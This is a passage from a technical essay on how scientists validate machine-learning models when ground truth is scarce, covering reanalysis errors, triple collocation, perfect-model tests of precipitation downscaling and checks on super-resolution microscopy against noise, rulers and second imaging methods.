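An error shared by many stations could pass almost entirely into ERA5. ERA5 starts from a short forecast, rejects readings that differ from it by more than 7.5 K, and combines the rest with weights based on assumed errors of 1.5 K for the forecast and 2 K for a station. A single station at the grid point would have a weight of 1.5²/(1.5² + 2²) = 0.36, so a reading 5 K too warm would raise the estimate by 1.8 K. Twenty stations at the same place, all 5 K too warm, would have a combined weight of 0.92 and raise it by 4.6 K. The combined weight is this high because the formula treats the stations' errors as independent, so that they would largely cancel, but a shared timing error doesn't cancel.

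If a tester used the same reports, matched to the same hour, ERA5 would look right on those mornings and GraphCast would look wrong. Withholding a random 15% of the Ethiopian stations would not help much, since many of them could have the same timing error as the stations that guide the model. The errors in withheld readings must also be independent of the errors in the readings the model uses.

### Estimating errors without a perfect instrument

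Comparing a model with a station gives only the sum of their errors. In the earlier example, we could split the 1.5 K misfit into 1.2 K and 0.9 K only because we assumed the first figure. With a third source of data, testers can estimate each source's error from the differences between the sources. Stoffelen (1998) introduced this method, triple collocation, in *Toward the true near-surface wind speed*. According to the NWP SAF technical report *Triple collocation* (2012), he developed it with winds from buoys, a satellite radar and a weather model.

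Let t be the true value, and let the model, station and satellite report t + a, t + b and t + c. The errors a, b and c each average zero. Multiplying two of the differences removes the truth:

(model − station) × (model − satellite) = (a − b)(a − c) = a² − ab − ac + bc

If the errors are uncorrelated, the last three terms average to zero over many cases, leaving the model's error variance. An equivalent calculation adds the mean squared differences between the model and each of the other two sources, subtracts the mean squared difference between those two sources, and halves the result.

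Suppose the errors are 0.9 K for the model, 1.2 K for the station and 1 K for the satellite. The mean squared differences are then 0.81 + 1.44 = 2.25 between model and station, 1.81 between model and satellite, and 2.44 between station and satellite. The tester can calculate the model's error variance from these three differences alone, as (2.25 + 1.81 − 2.44)/2 = 0.81, which corresponds to an error of 0.9 K.

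Now suppose the model and the station share part of their error, with a covariance of 0.5, perhaps because the model learned from a reanalysis that had used this station. Their mean squared difference falls from 2.25 to 1.25, and the same calculation gives different answers:

| | True error | Estimate with a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.90 K | 0.56 K |
| Station | 1.20 K | 0.97 K |
| Satellite | 1.00 K | 1.22 K |

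The shared covariance lowers the estimated variances of the model and the station by its full amount and raises the satellite's by the same amount, so the satellite, the only independent source, now appears to be the worst of the three. With a covariance of 0.9, the model's estimated variance would be −0.09.

*Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) compares winds that an AI method derived from satellite images with operational satellite winds and balloon measurements. It leaves ERA5 out of the calculation because ERA5 uses both the operational winds and the balloon measurements. The two satellite products may still share an error, but the paper points out that this would change both error variance estimates by the same amount and leave their order intact. In the table above, both variances likewise fall by 0.5 and the model still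 ranks ahead of the station. The paper attributes negative variances to small samples and sets them to zero, but a shared error can also produce them, however large the sample.

Researchers can reduce the risk of correlated errors by choosing instruments that work differently. *Assimilation of the SCATSAR-SWI with SURFEX* (2020), a study of soil moisture in Austria, combined radar-based data and a land model with data from a passive satellite sensor, because its method requires uncorrelated errors.

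Differences in scale can also give two sources a shared error. Suppose a station and a 3 km model both capture a valley wind that a 25 km reanalysis smooths out. If the tester wants the 25 km average, the valley wind counts as an error shared by the station and the 3 km model, so the reanalysis looks worse than it is. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) argues that such correlated errors should be expected, because three sources almost never measure over the same area.

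Triple collocation also can't detect a bias common to all three sources. In practice, testers choose one source as the standard and adjust the other two to its average and scale, so any bias in the standard remains. Vogelzang and Stoffelen, in *Quadruple collocation analysis of in-situ, scatterometer, and NWP winds*, extend the method to more sources and include representativeness errors. Four sources provide ten variances and covariances, while the basic method has eight unknowns: the variance of the truth, four error variances and three scale factors. So testers can estimate at most two shared errors, and they still have to decide which pairs of sources share them.

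## Does success where truth exists carry over to where it does not?

No one can yet check rainfall projections for the 2070s against measurements, and even today weather stations are too far apart to record most of the fine detail. Researchers therefore often test a model on a substitute problem whose answer they know, which they create by coarsening the data they have or by treating a simulation as the truth. They then have to argue that success on the substitute carries over to the real problem.

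### Coarsening the data one step further

Suppose an archive holds rainfall at 4 km resolution and users want it at 2 km. A tester averages the archive to 8 km, trains a model to recover the 4 km fields, and compares its output with the originals. If the model does well, the tester gives it the 4 km data, and it produces 2 km fields that nobody can check. Trusting those fields because of the test assumes that rain varies between 4 and 2 km in the same way as between 8 and 4 km.

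Satellite imaging has long relied on this test. In pansharpening, software combines a sharp black-and-white image with a blurrier colour image of the same scene. *Hyperspectral pansharpening* (2015), a review, describes the standard procedure, Wald's protocol. It requires the sharpened image to be consistent with the original colour image and to match what the same sensor would have recorded at the finer resolution. Nobody has that finer image, so testers lower the resolution of both inputs, run the software on them, and compare the result with the original colour image.

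*On the validation of pansharpening methods* (2021) notes that images reduced to a quarter of their resolution look very different from the originals, and doubts that conclusions drawn at that scale hold at full resolution. In *Progressive Alignment Degradation Learning for Pansharpening* (2025), for example, a network was trained on reduced images from the WorldView-3 satellite. As training continued, its outputs became more similar to the reduced-scale reference, but its full-resolution images looked worse and scored lower on a quality measure that needs no reference. The paper attributes this to the artificial degradation, which did not match the sensor's real blur, so the network learned to undo the wrong degradation.

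With rainfall, the assumption can fail even if the coarsening is exact. Suppose each 8 km stretch splits its rain 60 to 40 between its two halves, so that a stretch averaging 10 mm has halves of 12 and 8 mm. A model that learns this split passes the test. Applied to the wetter half, it predicts 14.4 and 9.6 mm for the two 2 km pieces. But if the rain falls in storms 2 km wide, one piece gets 24 mm and the other gets nothing, so the model underestimates the peak by 40%.

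Weather models can also produce rain differently at different scales. Models with coarse grids can't simulate the updraughts of individual thunderstorms, so they estimate the resulting rain with a formula. Models with grids of a few kilometres or less simulate the storms directly. The weather model in *Investigating two super-resolution methods for downscaling precipitation* (2020) used such a formula on its 9 km grid but not on its 1 km grid, and the paper's networks trained on actual pairs of 9 km and 1 km output. A coarsening test on the 9 km data alone would have shown only how well a network restores rain estimated by the formula.

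The coarse field may also be informative at one scale and nearly useless at another. In *Investigating the Robustness of Extreme Precipitation Super-Resolution Across Climates*, Largeau, Koch and colleagues (2025) used coarsened rain and elevation to predict how heavy the wettest hour of a summer month can be at each point on a 2.2 km grid of Switzerland. Rain coarsened to 13.2 km supplied 81% of the model's explanatory power, but at 52.8 km elevation mattered more. They put the crossover at about 31 km, where rain at opposite corners of a coarse square is no more closely related than rain and elevation are. A network that does well with 53 km inputs may mostly have learned where the mountains are, so its success is weak evidence that it can place a storm within a 13 km square.

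### Eight models over New Zealand

A perfect-model test treats a fine simulation as the truth, so it can evaluate a generative model at the scale users want and in a future climate.

Neelesh Rampal and colleagues ran a demanding version of this test in *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation*. They used 12 km simulations of New Zealand from one regional model, CCAM, driven by five global climate models. They trained eight networks on 137 years (1960–2096) of the simulation driven by one global model, then tested how well the networks reproduced daily rain in the simulations driven by the other four, which cover 560 years in total. The networks' inputs were wind, temperature and humidity at two heights on a grid of about 130 km, plus a detailed elevation map.

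The networks were a U-Net trained on squared error, two GANs, two diffusion models and three flow-matching models. Flow-matching models learn to move random noise towards a realistic field along nearly straight paths. Models with "Res" in their names correct a U-Net's prediction, as CorrDiff does.

The table shows the spectral distance between each model's power spectrum and the simulation's in the historical and future periods. It also shows the errors in end-of-century rainfall on the year's wettest day and in the percentage change in that rainfall since the historical period.

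| | Spectral distance, past / future (dB) | Wettest day, error (mm) | Change, error (points) | Change, mean bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 4.90 / 5.06 | 25.5 | 9.0 | −6.0 |
| ResGAN-v1 | 0.72 / 0.73 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| ResGAN-v2 | 2.42 / 1.90 | 9.3 | 8.4 | −6.9 |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 3.52 / 1.36 | 12.9 | 8.6 | −5.3 |
| ResDDPM (diffusion) | 0.65 / 0.41 | 6.5 | 8.7 | −5.3 |
| RCMFlow (flow matching) | 5.01 / 4.16 | 21.5 | 8.2 | −6.8 |
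| RCM-tFlow (flow matching) | 0.68 / 0.62 | 6.4 | 6.2 | −1.7 |
| Res-tFM (flow matching) | 1.59 / 0.85 | 8.1 | 9.1 | −6.8 |

ResDDPM had the best spectra and almost the smallest error in the wettest day itself. But its error in the change was 8.7 percentage points, hardly better than the blurry U-Net's 9.0. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between future spectral distance and error in the change was only about 0.24.

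A model can get the amounts nearly right and the change badly wrong. Suppose rainfall on the wettest day increases from 100 to 120 mm. A model that gives 100 and 112 mm is never more than 7% off, but its increase is 12% instead of 20%. A model that gives 50 and 60 mm gets the percentage increase exactly right, even though both amounts are half the true values.

ResGAN-v1 had by far the worst-calibrated ensemble. Its rank histogram, which counts where the truth falls among ten members, deviated from flat by 0.133, compared with 0.016 or less for DDPM and the three flow-matching models. Its members were nearly identical, so they would be useless for judging the uncertainty on a given day. Yet its error in the change was only 6.6 points, with no average bias. A climate record needs the right mix of days, which a model can produce from the variety of weather in its inputs even if its outputs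 for any one day are nearly identical. RCM-tFlow did well on most measures, with a nearly flat rank histogram, good spectra and the smallest error in the change, at 6.2 points.

It isn't clear why these two models succeeded. Rampal and colleagues suggest that ResGAN-v1 may benefit from a loss function that penalises errors in the heaviest rain and scores each output individually, and that RCM-tFlow may benefit from starting with noise that contains more extreme values. But ResGAN-v2 has the same penalty, though it scores the ensemble average, and Res-tFM starts from the same kind of noise. ResGAN-v2 and Res-tFM both underestimated the change by almost 7 points. The researchers call their explanations largely speculative and write that the skill may have emerged "partly by chance". Luck is less likely for ResGAN-v1, because it has captured such changes in several earlier studies.

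Retraining each design from several random starts would test for luck more directly. Singh, Papalexiou and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive inter-comparison of generative AI models for super-resolution precipitation downscaling*, did this by training ten copies each of a U-Net, a GAN and a diffusion model. The models restored detail to coarsened rain data from a part of the United States outside their training data. The copies differed more from each other than repeated draws from one copy did, so a ranking based on one copy of each design could change after retraining.

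The choice of withheld climate model also matters. The eight networks' errors in the change ranged only from 5.9 to 6.8 points in the simulation driven by NorESM2-MM, but from 5.8 to 10.6 in the one driven by CNRM-CM6-1. A team that had withheld only NorESM2-MM would have concluded that the choice of network hardly mattered.

Unfamiliar climate models don't explain most of the failure, however. In the simulation used for training, the six weaker networks had even larger errors in the change in extremes, between 10.8 and 16.3 points. They learned to predict single days, but that change depends on a small number of days over decades.

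These scores also measure little of the fine detail in the change. Rampal and colleagues averaged the changes over blocks of 10 × 10 grid cells, about 120 km across, to avoid penalising small errors in position. A model could therefore score well even if it put the largest increase in the wrong valley.

### Training with and without the future

The New Zealand networks had trained on simulated years up to 2096, but a network that learns from observations can train only on past years. *CORDEX-ML-Bench*, published in June 2026, measured how much difference this makes. Thirteen institutions contributed 40 model configurations, which turned daily fields on a grid of about 200 km into temperature and rain at about 10 km over the European Alps, New Zealand and Southern Africa. The organisers withheld the test answers so that nobody could tune a model to them.

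Each configuration was trained once on simulated weather for 1961–1980 and once on those years plus 2080–2099. The organisers then compared the models' changes in extremes from 1981–2000 to 2041–2060 with those in the regional simulations.

| | Change in the simulations | Most models, trained on the past only | Most models, future years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the year | +2.3 to +2.7 °C | +1.5 to +2.0 °C | within 0.1–0.3 °C of the simulations |
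| Wettest day of the year | +7.5% to +18.5% | +2% to +8% | about 5 points higher, mostly still too low |

Training on future years therefore largely corrected the predictions of temperature extremes but not those of rainfall extremes. In New Zealand, some models trained only on the past even predicted slightly less rain on the wettest day, whereas the simulation showed an increase of 18.5%. Twenty years contain only 20 yearly maxima at each grid point, and the heaviest rain often comes from local storms that the coarse inputs barely constrain.

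The second training set was also twice as long, which could account for some of the improvement. The organisers think this effect was small, because most models scored about equally well on past years with either training set.

For temperature, tests on past years were a poor guide to which model would do best in the future. Some models trained only on the past rose from a low rank in 1981–2000 to a high one in 2041–2060, while others fell. Adding future years to the training data removed most of these changes in rank. For rain, the ranking was fairly stable between the two periods, but nearly all the models underestimated the change in rain. The overall ranking excludes this error because the simulated changes in the wettest day are so noisy that high- and low-ranked models had similar pointwise errors. The benchmark also does not yet include a test of calibration.

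A team that trains on observations can't add future years to its training data. It could run the same kind of test in a simulator to estimate how far its model would fall short, but it couldn't correct its projection by adding that shortfall, because the shortfall varied with the region and the model.

### The same weather in a warmer climate

A model may do worse in a warmer climate because heavier rain is harder to predict or because the relationships it learned no longer hold. To separate these causes, Largeau and colleagues train one version of a model on the present climate and another on a warm climate, then test both on that warm climate. They define the robustness gap as the first version's error minus the second's.

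The data came from a simulation of the 11 summers from 1999 to 2009 and a rerun of the same summers with warming added at the boundaries. Because the sequence of weather is nearly the same in both, the comparison isolates the effects of heat and moisture. It can't show what would happen if storms also took different tracks.

They compared a flexible statistical model, which fits curves, with a simpler one that fits straight lines, both trained on present summers. The errors below measure the distance between the predicted and simulated distributions of heavy rain. The errors for present summers come from areas withheld from training.

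| Input grid | Curves, present | Lines, present | Curves, warmer | Lines, warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 km | 3.61 | 3.67 | 5.18 | 4.39 |
| 26.4 km | 5.51 | 5.31 | 10.10 | 7.12 |
| 52.8 km | 6.05 | 6.74 | 12.57 | 7.60 |

With 52.8 km inputs, a tester who had only present-day data would choose the flexible model, but its error doubles in the warmer climate. The warmer rain is not inherently harder to predict. At 13.2 km, a flexible model trained on the warmer summers had an error of 3.55 in withheld areas, about the same as a flexible model trained on present-day data had in the present climate.

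The robustness gap grew sharply above the 90th percentile, partly because rare events depend most on how heavy the distribution's tail is. The parameter that measures tail heaviness was 0.19 in the flexible model trained on present summers and 0.25 in the one trained on warmer summers. If nothing else changed, this difference would move the 90th percentile about 8% further from the distribution's centre and the 99th percentile about 17% further. A good score for moderately heavy rain is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on the rarest storms. The estimates for those storms are also uncertain because each grid point had only 33 monthly maxima per climate.

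### A climate with no fine simulation

Sometimes even a simulated reference is missing. Few fine-resolution simulations exist of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. To study it, Dong, Hurrell and Barnes (2026), in *Precipitation diffusion downscaling and application to out-of-distribution simulations*, trained a generative model to turn fields on a 4° grid into daily rain on a 0.25° grid over the contiguous United States. The training data were 750 years of detailed global simulations without injection, covering both past and strongly warming climates.

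The generative model did well where the team had a reference. In withheld simulations, precipitation on the wettest day of the year increased by 5.26 mm on average. The model gave an increase of 5.14 mm, and an older statistical method gave 4.13 mm. The team then applied the model to coarse simulations from a newer climate model, with and without injection. Injection reduced the projected increase in wettest-day precipitation by about 45%.

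Dong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this figure directly. They assume that the relationship between coarse weather and fine rain is the same with injection as without it. The model's coarse inputs are rain, total water vapour and the height of one pressure level. If injection changed how concentrated storms are without changing these three inputs, the model's output would not reflect the change.

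The team tested the model with the newer climate model's fields for 1980–2004. The average rainfall it generated differed from that of the detailed simulations by less than 5%. However, the team had first adjusted the input values at each grid point to match the detailed simulations, and this adjustment accounts for some of the agreement.

In the withheld simulations, the older statistical method matched the percentage changes within river basins about as well as the generative model did. With the newer climate model, where there was no reference, it projected increases in the frequency of extreme rain almost twice as large as the generative model's in three regions, including California. The two methods' similar results on the withheld simulations could not show which projection to trust.

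The team also deliberately gave up some accuracy by coarsening the climate models' 1° fields to 4°. A generative model trained on the 1° fields did poorly with inputs from the newer climate model, and coarsening removed detail that the two climate models represent differently. Choosing the design with the lowest error in the perfect-model test could therefore have produced a worse model for the real task.

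### When the simulator is wrong

In most of these tests, the coarse input and the fine reference come from the same source, which avoids biases between them, as *RainScaleGAN* (2025) explains. Real inputs make the task much harder. The network in *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* had a CRPS of 0.023 mm per hour when it restored coarsened radar images. The same design had a CRPS of 0.086, nearly four times as high, when it started from real weather forecasts.

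A climate model's lasting biases, such as rain at the wrong time of day, can also remain after downscaling adds detail, as *Fast and accurate learned multiresolution dynamical downscaling for precipitation* (2021) warns. Coarsened fields retain information from the fine simulation they came from. For example, a storm in the regional simulation changes the average humidity around it, and a network can learn to use that change, which is absent from a global model's own fields. For reasons like these, *CORDEX-ML-Bench* describes its errors as likely lower bounds on those in real use. Its organisers have planned tests with raw global fields but have not yet reported them.

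Even with perfect inputs, a perfect-model test can't detect an error in the simulator. Suppose the wettest day becomes 7% heavier per degree of warming in the simulator but 10% heavier in the real atmosphere. After three degrees, a network that copies the simulator exactly predicts an increase of about 21% instead of 30% and gets a perfect score. A network that happened to predict the correct 30% would score worse. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* states that its goal is to reproduce the regional simulations, including their biases.

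Withholding global climate models only partly addresses this. All five New Zealand simulations used CCAM, so they share its way of producing rain. If CCAM puts too little rain on the sheltered side of a mountain range, it probably does so in all five, and a network that learned the error would score better for reproducing it in every test.

Training on one regional simulator and testing on another would expose some of these errors. A poor score could mean that the network failed or that the simulators differ, and it would not show which simulator is closer to reality. A good score would be more encouraging, but less so if both simulators used similar formulas for storms, because they could then share an error.

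## How do microscopists check structures below the resolution limit?

Microscopists can sometimes check a sharpened image against a finer measurement, because a structure inside a cell exists now, unlike future rainfall. An ordinary light microscope can't provide that measurement because it separates two points only if they are at least 0.61λ/NA apart, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For light of 580 nm and an NA of 1.4, the limit is 253 nm.

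Some physical methods, such as single-molecule localisation microscopy, can resolve structures below this limit. In this method, fluorescent molecules blink, so only a few shine in each frame and their blurred spots rarely overlap. Software can locate the centre of an isolated spot with an error much smaller than the spot's width. If the spot has a standard deviation of 100 nm and 400 photons reach the camera, the error is about 100/√400 = 5 nm. But the method needs thousands of frames, which can take minutes to collect, and movement and bleaching usually make that impractical in a living cell. Most checks therefore rely on the data already collected or on a different sample.

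### Blurring the output again

The least independent check uses the same kind of image that the software sharpened. *NanoJ*, a paper on a microscopy toolbox, describes SQUIRREL, a program that compares a super-resolved image with an ordinary image of the same region. SQUIRREL blurs the sharp image until it matches the ordinary one as closely as possible, then maps the remaining differences. It also gives two overall scores, a correlation that ignores brightness and a root-mean-square error that depends on it.

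This is a form of the data-consistency check, so it can't distinguish one thick filament from two thin ones that blur to the same line. SQUIRREL also chooses the width of the blur to fit the images, which can hide errors in the filament's width. Suppose a filament is 50 nm wide and the microscope's blur is 250 nm wide, both with bell-shaped profiles. The line in the ordinary image is then √(50² + 250²) = 255 nm wide. If the software draws every filament 150 nm wide, a fitted blur of 206 nm also gives 255 nm, so the images match. A tester who had measured the microscope's blur separately would notice that the fitted blur was too narrow.

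The map can also flag the wrong places. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively mapping local quality of super-resolution microscopy by rolling Fourier ring correlation*, simulated a grid lit more brightly in the centre than at the edges. The true error was 1.00 at the edges and 0.75 in the centre, but re-blurring gave errors of 0.17 at the edges and 0.40 in the centre. *Sub-diffraction error mapping for localisation microscopy images*, which presents a rival method, found that SQUIRREL reported its largest errors where the two images differed in brightness. Brightness at a point in a localisation image depends on how often the software located a molecule there, so it can differ from the brightness in the ordinary image even where the shape is right.

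Still, the check works on any unknown structure because it needs only an ordinary image. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, it found missing stretches of filament that their own method did not detect.

### Comparing two halves of the data

Their own method starts from a different question, which is whether the detail appears again in independent data. The tester splits the data into two halves, for example the odd and even frames of a recording, and reconstructs an image from each. Fourier ring correlation (FRC) is the correlation between the two images at each spatial frequency. After a Fourier transform, waves of similar length lie on a ring, and for each ring the tester computes:

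FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √( Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|² )

F₁ and F₂ are complex numbers that give the amplitude of the same wave in each image and the position of its crests. The star denotes complex conjugation, which makes the product large and positive only if the crests coincide. If a ring contains two waves, with amplitudes 3 and 1 in one image and 3 and −1 in the other, its FRC is (9 − 1)/√(10 × 10) = 0.8.

The Fourier ring correlation (FRC) usually falls from near 1 for broad features to near 0 for the finest ones. In *Transient binding facilitates super‐resolution imaging of functional amyloid fibrils on living bacteria*, Foust, Kolli and colleagues randomly split the located molecules into two halves and took the resolution from the frequency at which the FRC crosses 1/7. If it crosses at 25 waves per micrometre, the resolution is 40 nm.

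The threshold of 1/7, or 0.143, is the correlation between the two halves at which the image from all the data would have a correlation of 0.5 with the unknown truth. If the signal in a ring has power S and each half adds independent noise of power N, the halves have a correlation of S/(S + N), which equals 1/7 when N is 6S. Averaging the halves reduces the noise power to 3S, so the combined image has a correlation of √(S/(S + 3S)) = 0.5 with the truth. Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013) cite this equivalence in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*. The threshold is lenient because the combined image still contains three times as much noise power as signal power at the stated resolution.

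A single resolution value for a whole image can hide regions where the resolution is worse. Zhao and colleagues therefore slide a small window across both images, compute the FRC at each position and assign the resulting resolution to the window's central pixel. A small window contains few waves per ring, which makes chance agreement more common, so they replace the 1/7 cut-off with a stricter one, three standard deviations above what noise alone would give. In the simulated grid, this rolling FRC gave a resolution of 29 nm in the centre, where the reconstructed lines were 33 nm wide, and 80 nm at the edge, where they were 80 nm wide. In real images of microtubules, resolution was worst where the filaments crossed, and a biologist may need to know whether there is one filament or two in those places.

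FRC can be applied to any structure, but it measures only whether detail is reproducible. The argument for the 1/7 threshold holds only if everything false in the images differs between the halves. If the software adds the same invented detail to both, with power H, the correlation becomes (S + H)/(S + H + N). With no real signal and H equal to N, the correlation is 0.5, well above the threshold. A network that ignored its input and always produced the same image would score 1 at every frequency. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and combine rolling FRC with re-blurring, which can find large shared errors. An invented pair of filaments would still pass both checks if it appeared in both halves and matched the measured image when blurred.

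### A portrait from pure noise

Cryo-electron microscopy provides the best-known example of shared false detail. Researchers freeze many copies of a molecule and take an extremely noisy image of each. To get a clear picture, they have to align the images before averaging them, often by matching each one to a template. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) analyses what happens when the images contain only noise and the template is a portrait of Einstein. The software shifts each image to the position where it best matches the portrait, and the average of the shifted images resembles Einstein.

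For example, suppose the template is (1, 0, 0, 0) and each "image" is four random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best alignment moves the largest number into first place. The largest number is 1.03 on average, and the other three average −0.34. The mean of many aligned images is therefore close to (1.03, −0.34, −0.34, −0.34), which has the template's peak although the data contained no signal. If a tester splits the images into two halves and aligns both to this template, the two averages are nearly the same, so their FRC is close to 1.

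More data make the problem worse. Balanov and colleagues prove that as the number of noise images grows, the phases of their average, which determine where edges and contours lie, converge to the template's phases. With ten times as many images, the mean squared difference between the average's phases and the template's falls to about a tenth. Convergence is fastest for the strongest waves in the template.

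In 2013, this concern led to a dispute over a published structure of an HIV molecule. Four further papers debated whether the images contained molecules or only noise. The bias can also enter before alignment, when software searches the images for patches that resemble a template. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that patches selected this way from pure noise can produce a false structure.

The standard remedy is to split the data in half at the start and align each half to its own reference, which researchers call the gold standard. According to Chen and colleagues, the field had known about it for at least 12 years by 2013, but few used it. Researchers had reason to avoid it, because half the data gives a less accurate reference and a falsely high resolution makes a project look better to colleagues and funders. Even separate halves can share a bias. *Cryo electron microscopy to determine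 the structure of macromolecular complexes* notes that other processing choices, such as the mask that cuts out the molecule, affect both halves.

Chen and colleagues proposed a further test. They replace all detail in the raw images finer than a chosen scale with noise of the same power, then repeat the entire analysis. Any agreement between the halves at finer scales must then come from the processing. If the correlation is 0.5 with the real data and 0.2 with the substituted noise, the corrected correlation is (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375. When they tested images of an enzyme, the amount of false detail varied greatly between procedures. The best procedure showed none and reached a resolution of about 0.6 nm. But the test does not show whether the final map retains a bias from the initial model.

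In another check, researchers photograph the same molecules twice, tilting the stage by a known angle of about 20° in between. They then use the finished map to work out each molecule's orientation in both images. If the map is right, the two orientations should differ by the tilt angle.

A neural network's training data can bias its output, as the portrait did. The two halves of a recording aren't independent if the same network sharpens both. Training a separate network for each half would help only with errors that differ between the networks, and both could still learn to expect smooth, continuous filaments.

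Anyone can test a network by giving it noise, however. In *DeBCR*, Li, Yushkevich and colleagues (2026) gave an input with almost no signal to UniFMIR, a large model trained on many kinds of microscope image, and to their own much smaller network. UniFMIR produced false patterns, while the smaller network produced an unstructured output. Passing this test shows that a network does not invent structure from noise alone, but it may still add a second filament to a real one.

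### Objects of known shape

A microscopist can avoid shared errors by imaging an object whose structure is already known. DNA origami is DNA folded into a designed shape, and manufacturers use it to make tiny rulers with fluorescent marks a fixed distance apart. In *Uncertainty-Aware Localization Microscopy by Variational Diffusion*, Seitz and Liu (2026) used rulers with marks 94 nm apart to test a diffusion model they had trained entirely on simulated images.

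Seitz and Liu used the model to generate 100 sharp versions of one elongated spot in the blurred image. They counted the molecules in each version, took the most common number, and fitted two bell curves to the molecules' positions. The centres were 87.1 nm apart, about 7% too close. They suggest that the blurred image had lost some of the information, or that the blur in the training simulations differed slightly from the microscope's. They report a distance for only this spot, so the result doesn't show how much the error varies between rulers.

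In simulated images, some spots appeared in only some draws, and positions varied more where molecules were crowded. Within a simulated image of 100 molecules, the spots whose positions varied most also tended to have the largest errors. FRC was less informative in a separate test on microtubules. The diffusion model and an older localisation program had similar curves, although the researchers judged the diffusion model's image of a crowded sample to be more consistent with microtubule structure.

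Cells also contain natural rulers. Nuclear pores, the channels through the envelope around the cell nucleus, each have eight similar units arranged in a ring roughly 100 nm across. They test a method under more realistic conditions than a ruler on clean glass, including background light from the rest of the cell. But fluorescent labels often miss some of the eight units. A network that had learned to produce complete rings would fill in the gaps and might appear more accurate than one that correctly showed them.

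Testers can control the pattern they image by using a micromirror device. In *From Stars to Molecules*, Vašinka, Juráň and colleagues (2025) switched tiny mirrors on and off to create points of light at chosen positions, then photographed them through a low-resolution microscope. Their network, also trained only on simulations, reconstructed an image of nearly 200 points and separated some that were 1 pixel apart, although the microscope's resolution limit was 3.9 pixels. They note that the set-up does not fully replicate real microscopy, because the points lie on a flat grid under uniform light.

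Success on a ruler or a mirror pattern shows that a method can cope with a particular blur, brightness and level of noise. Whether it will work as well on an unknown structure depends on how closely that structure resembles the test object. Both networks had learned from images of separate points, and the rulers and mirrors also appeared as separate points, so neither test shows how the networks would handle a continuous membrane. Knowing the answer in advance is another risk, because a network trained only on 94 nm rulers would probably report 94 nm for a 70 nm ruler too. A stricter test would use several lengths that the network's developers had not seen.

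### The same sample by another method

The most direct check measures the unknown structure itself in a different way. Dostálová, Vašinka and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration-free single-frame super-resolution fluorescence microscopy*, did this for fluorescent molecules fixed in a thin plastic layer. Their network sharpened a single 150-millisecond camera frame. The researchers then kept the light on and recorded the molecules as they bleached. They located each molecule from the drop in light when it went dark, which let them build a reference map of the molecules in the original frame.

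The table gives the mean absolute error against this reference for three images, in units of 10⁻⁵. Richardson–Lucy deconvolution is a classical way of reversing blur, ThunderSTORM fits several overlapping spots at once, and DECODE is an earlier neural network.

| | Richardson–Lucy | ThunderSTORM | DECODE | New network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4.64 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Image 2 | 3.98 | 3.5 | 4.49 | 2.27 |
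| Image 3 | 3.52 | 4.0 | 4.58 | 3.34 |

The new network had the lowest error each time, but in the third image it was only 5% better than the classical method. ThunderSTORM and DECODE normally work on long recordings of blinking molecules, so a single crowded frame puts them at a disadvantage. The reference is also an estimate, since two molecules that bleach at the same moment may look like one. Because the bleaching method destroys the fluorescence and needs molecules that stay still, it can't be used to check a moving structure in a live cell.

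For cells, researchers more often use a second kind of microscope. Stimulated emission depletion (STED) microscopy shines a ring of light around each scanned point to switch off the surrounding fluorescence, which makes the image physically sharper. *DeBCR* compared several networks on ordinary and STED images of actin filaments in living neurons. A diffusion model and a GAN produced patterns that were absent from the STED images. In a similar test on bacteria, five networks introduced false patterns. One of them was a plain U-Net, so non-generative models can hallucinate too. A sixth network avoided false patterns but recovered less detail.

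These judgements have limits. The researchers identified false patterns by eye while promoting their own network. The bacteria had also drifted between the two images, so the researchers could not use one of the usual similarity scores. The reference for the bacteria came from structured illumination microscopy, which computes a sharp image from several patterned exposures and can produce its own artefacts.

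An earlier study suggests that some of the false structures a diffusion model produces are avoidable. In *Microscopy image reconstruction with physics-informed denoising diffusion probabilistic model*, Li, della Maggiora and colleagues (2024) added the microscope's blur to the training objective to penalise outputs inconsistent with the blurred image. The plain diffusion model produced structures that did not exist, while the version with the penalty stayed close to the reference. It also did better on localisation images of proteins in a cell nucleus, which neither version was trained on. If the penalty caused the improvement, some of the plain model's false structures probably contradicted the blurred image, and re-blurring the output could have exposed them.

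Two fluorescence images of the same sample also rely on the same dye. If the dye missed part of a filament, both images show a gap, and a network that correctly filled the gap would be marked wrong. Electron microscopy avoids this problem because it shows membranes and other dense material without fluorescent dyes. In correlative microscopy, researchers image a cell with light and then with electrons. They usually have to fix or freeze the cell in between, which can distort it, and they must align the two images with an error smaller than the detail they want to check. An electron image may confirm that there are two filaments without showing which protein they are made of.

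A second measurement of the same sample shows whether a structure is present, as far as the second method is reliable. For a cell that has only a blurred image, researchers have to assume that the network makes errors at about the same rate as in the checked sample. This assumption is more plausible for the same protein in the same cell type than for a structure nobody has seen before.

### Detecting false stains without the real stain

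A network can also learn to flag bad outputs. *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AQuA, which checks computer-generated tissue stains. Pathologists normally dye a tissue slice so that cell nuclei look blue or purple and the rest pink. Virtual staining generates this image from the faint natural fluorescence of an undyed slice. AQuA's success is only indirect evidence that this approach would work for detail below the resolution limit, because virtual staining adds contrast rather than finer resolution, and researchers can dye the slice afterwards to see the true result.

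AQuA uses one network to convert the virtual stain back into a fluorescence image and another to stain that image again. Small faults in the original virtual stain grow over several rounds, and a classifier takes the whole sequence as input. The researchers trained the classifier on bad stains from networks whose training they had stopped early and good stains from networks that had finished training.

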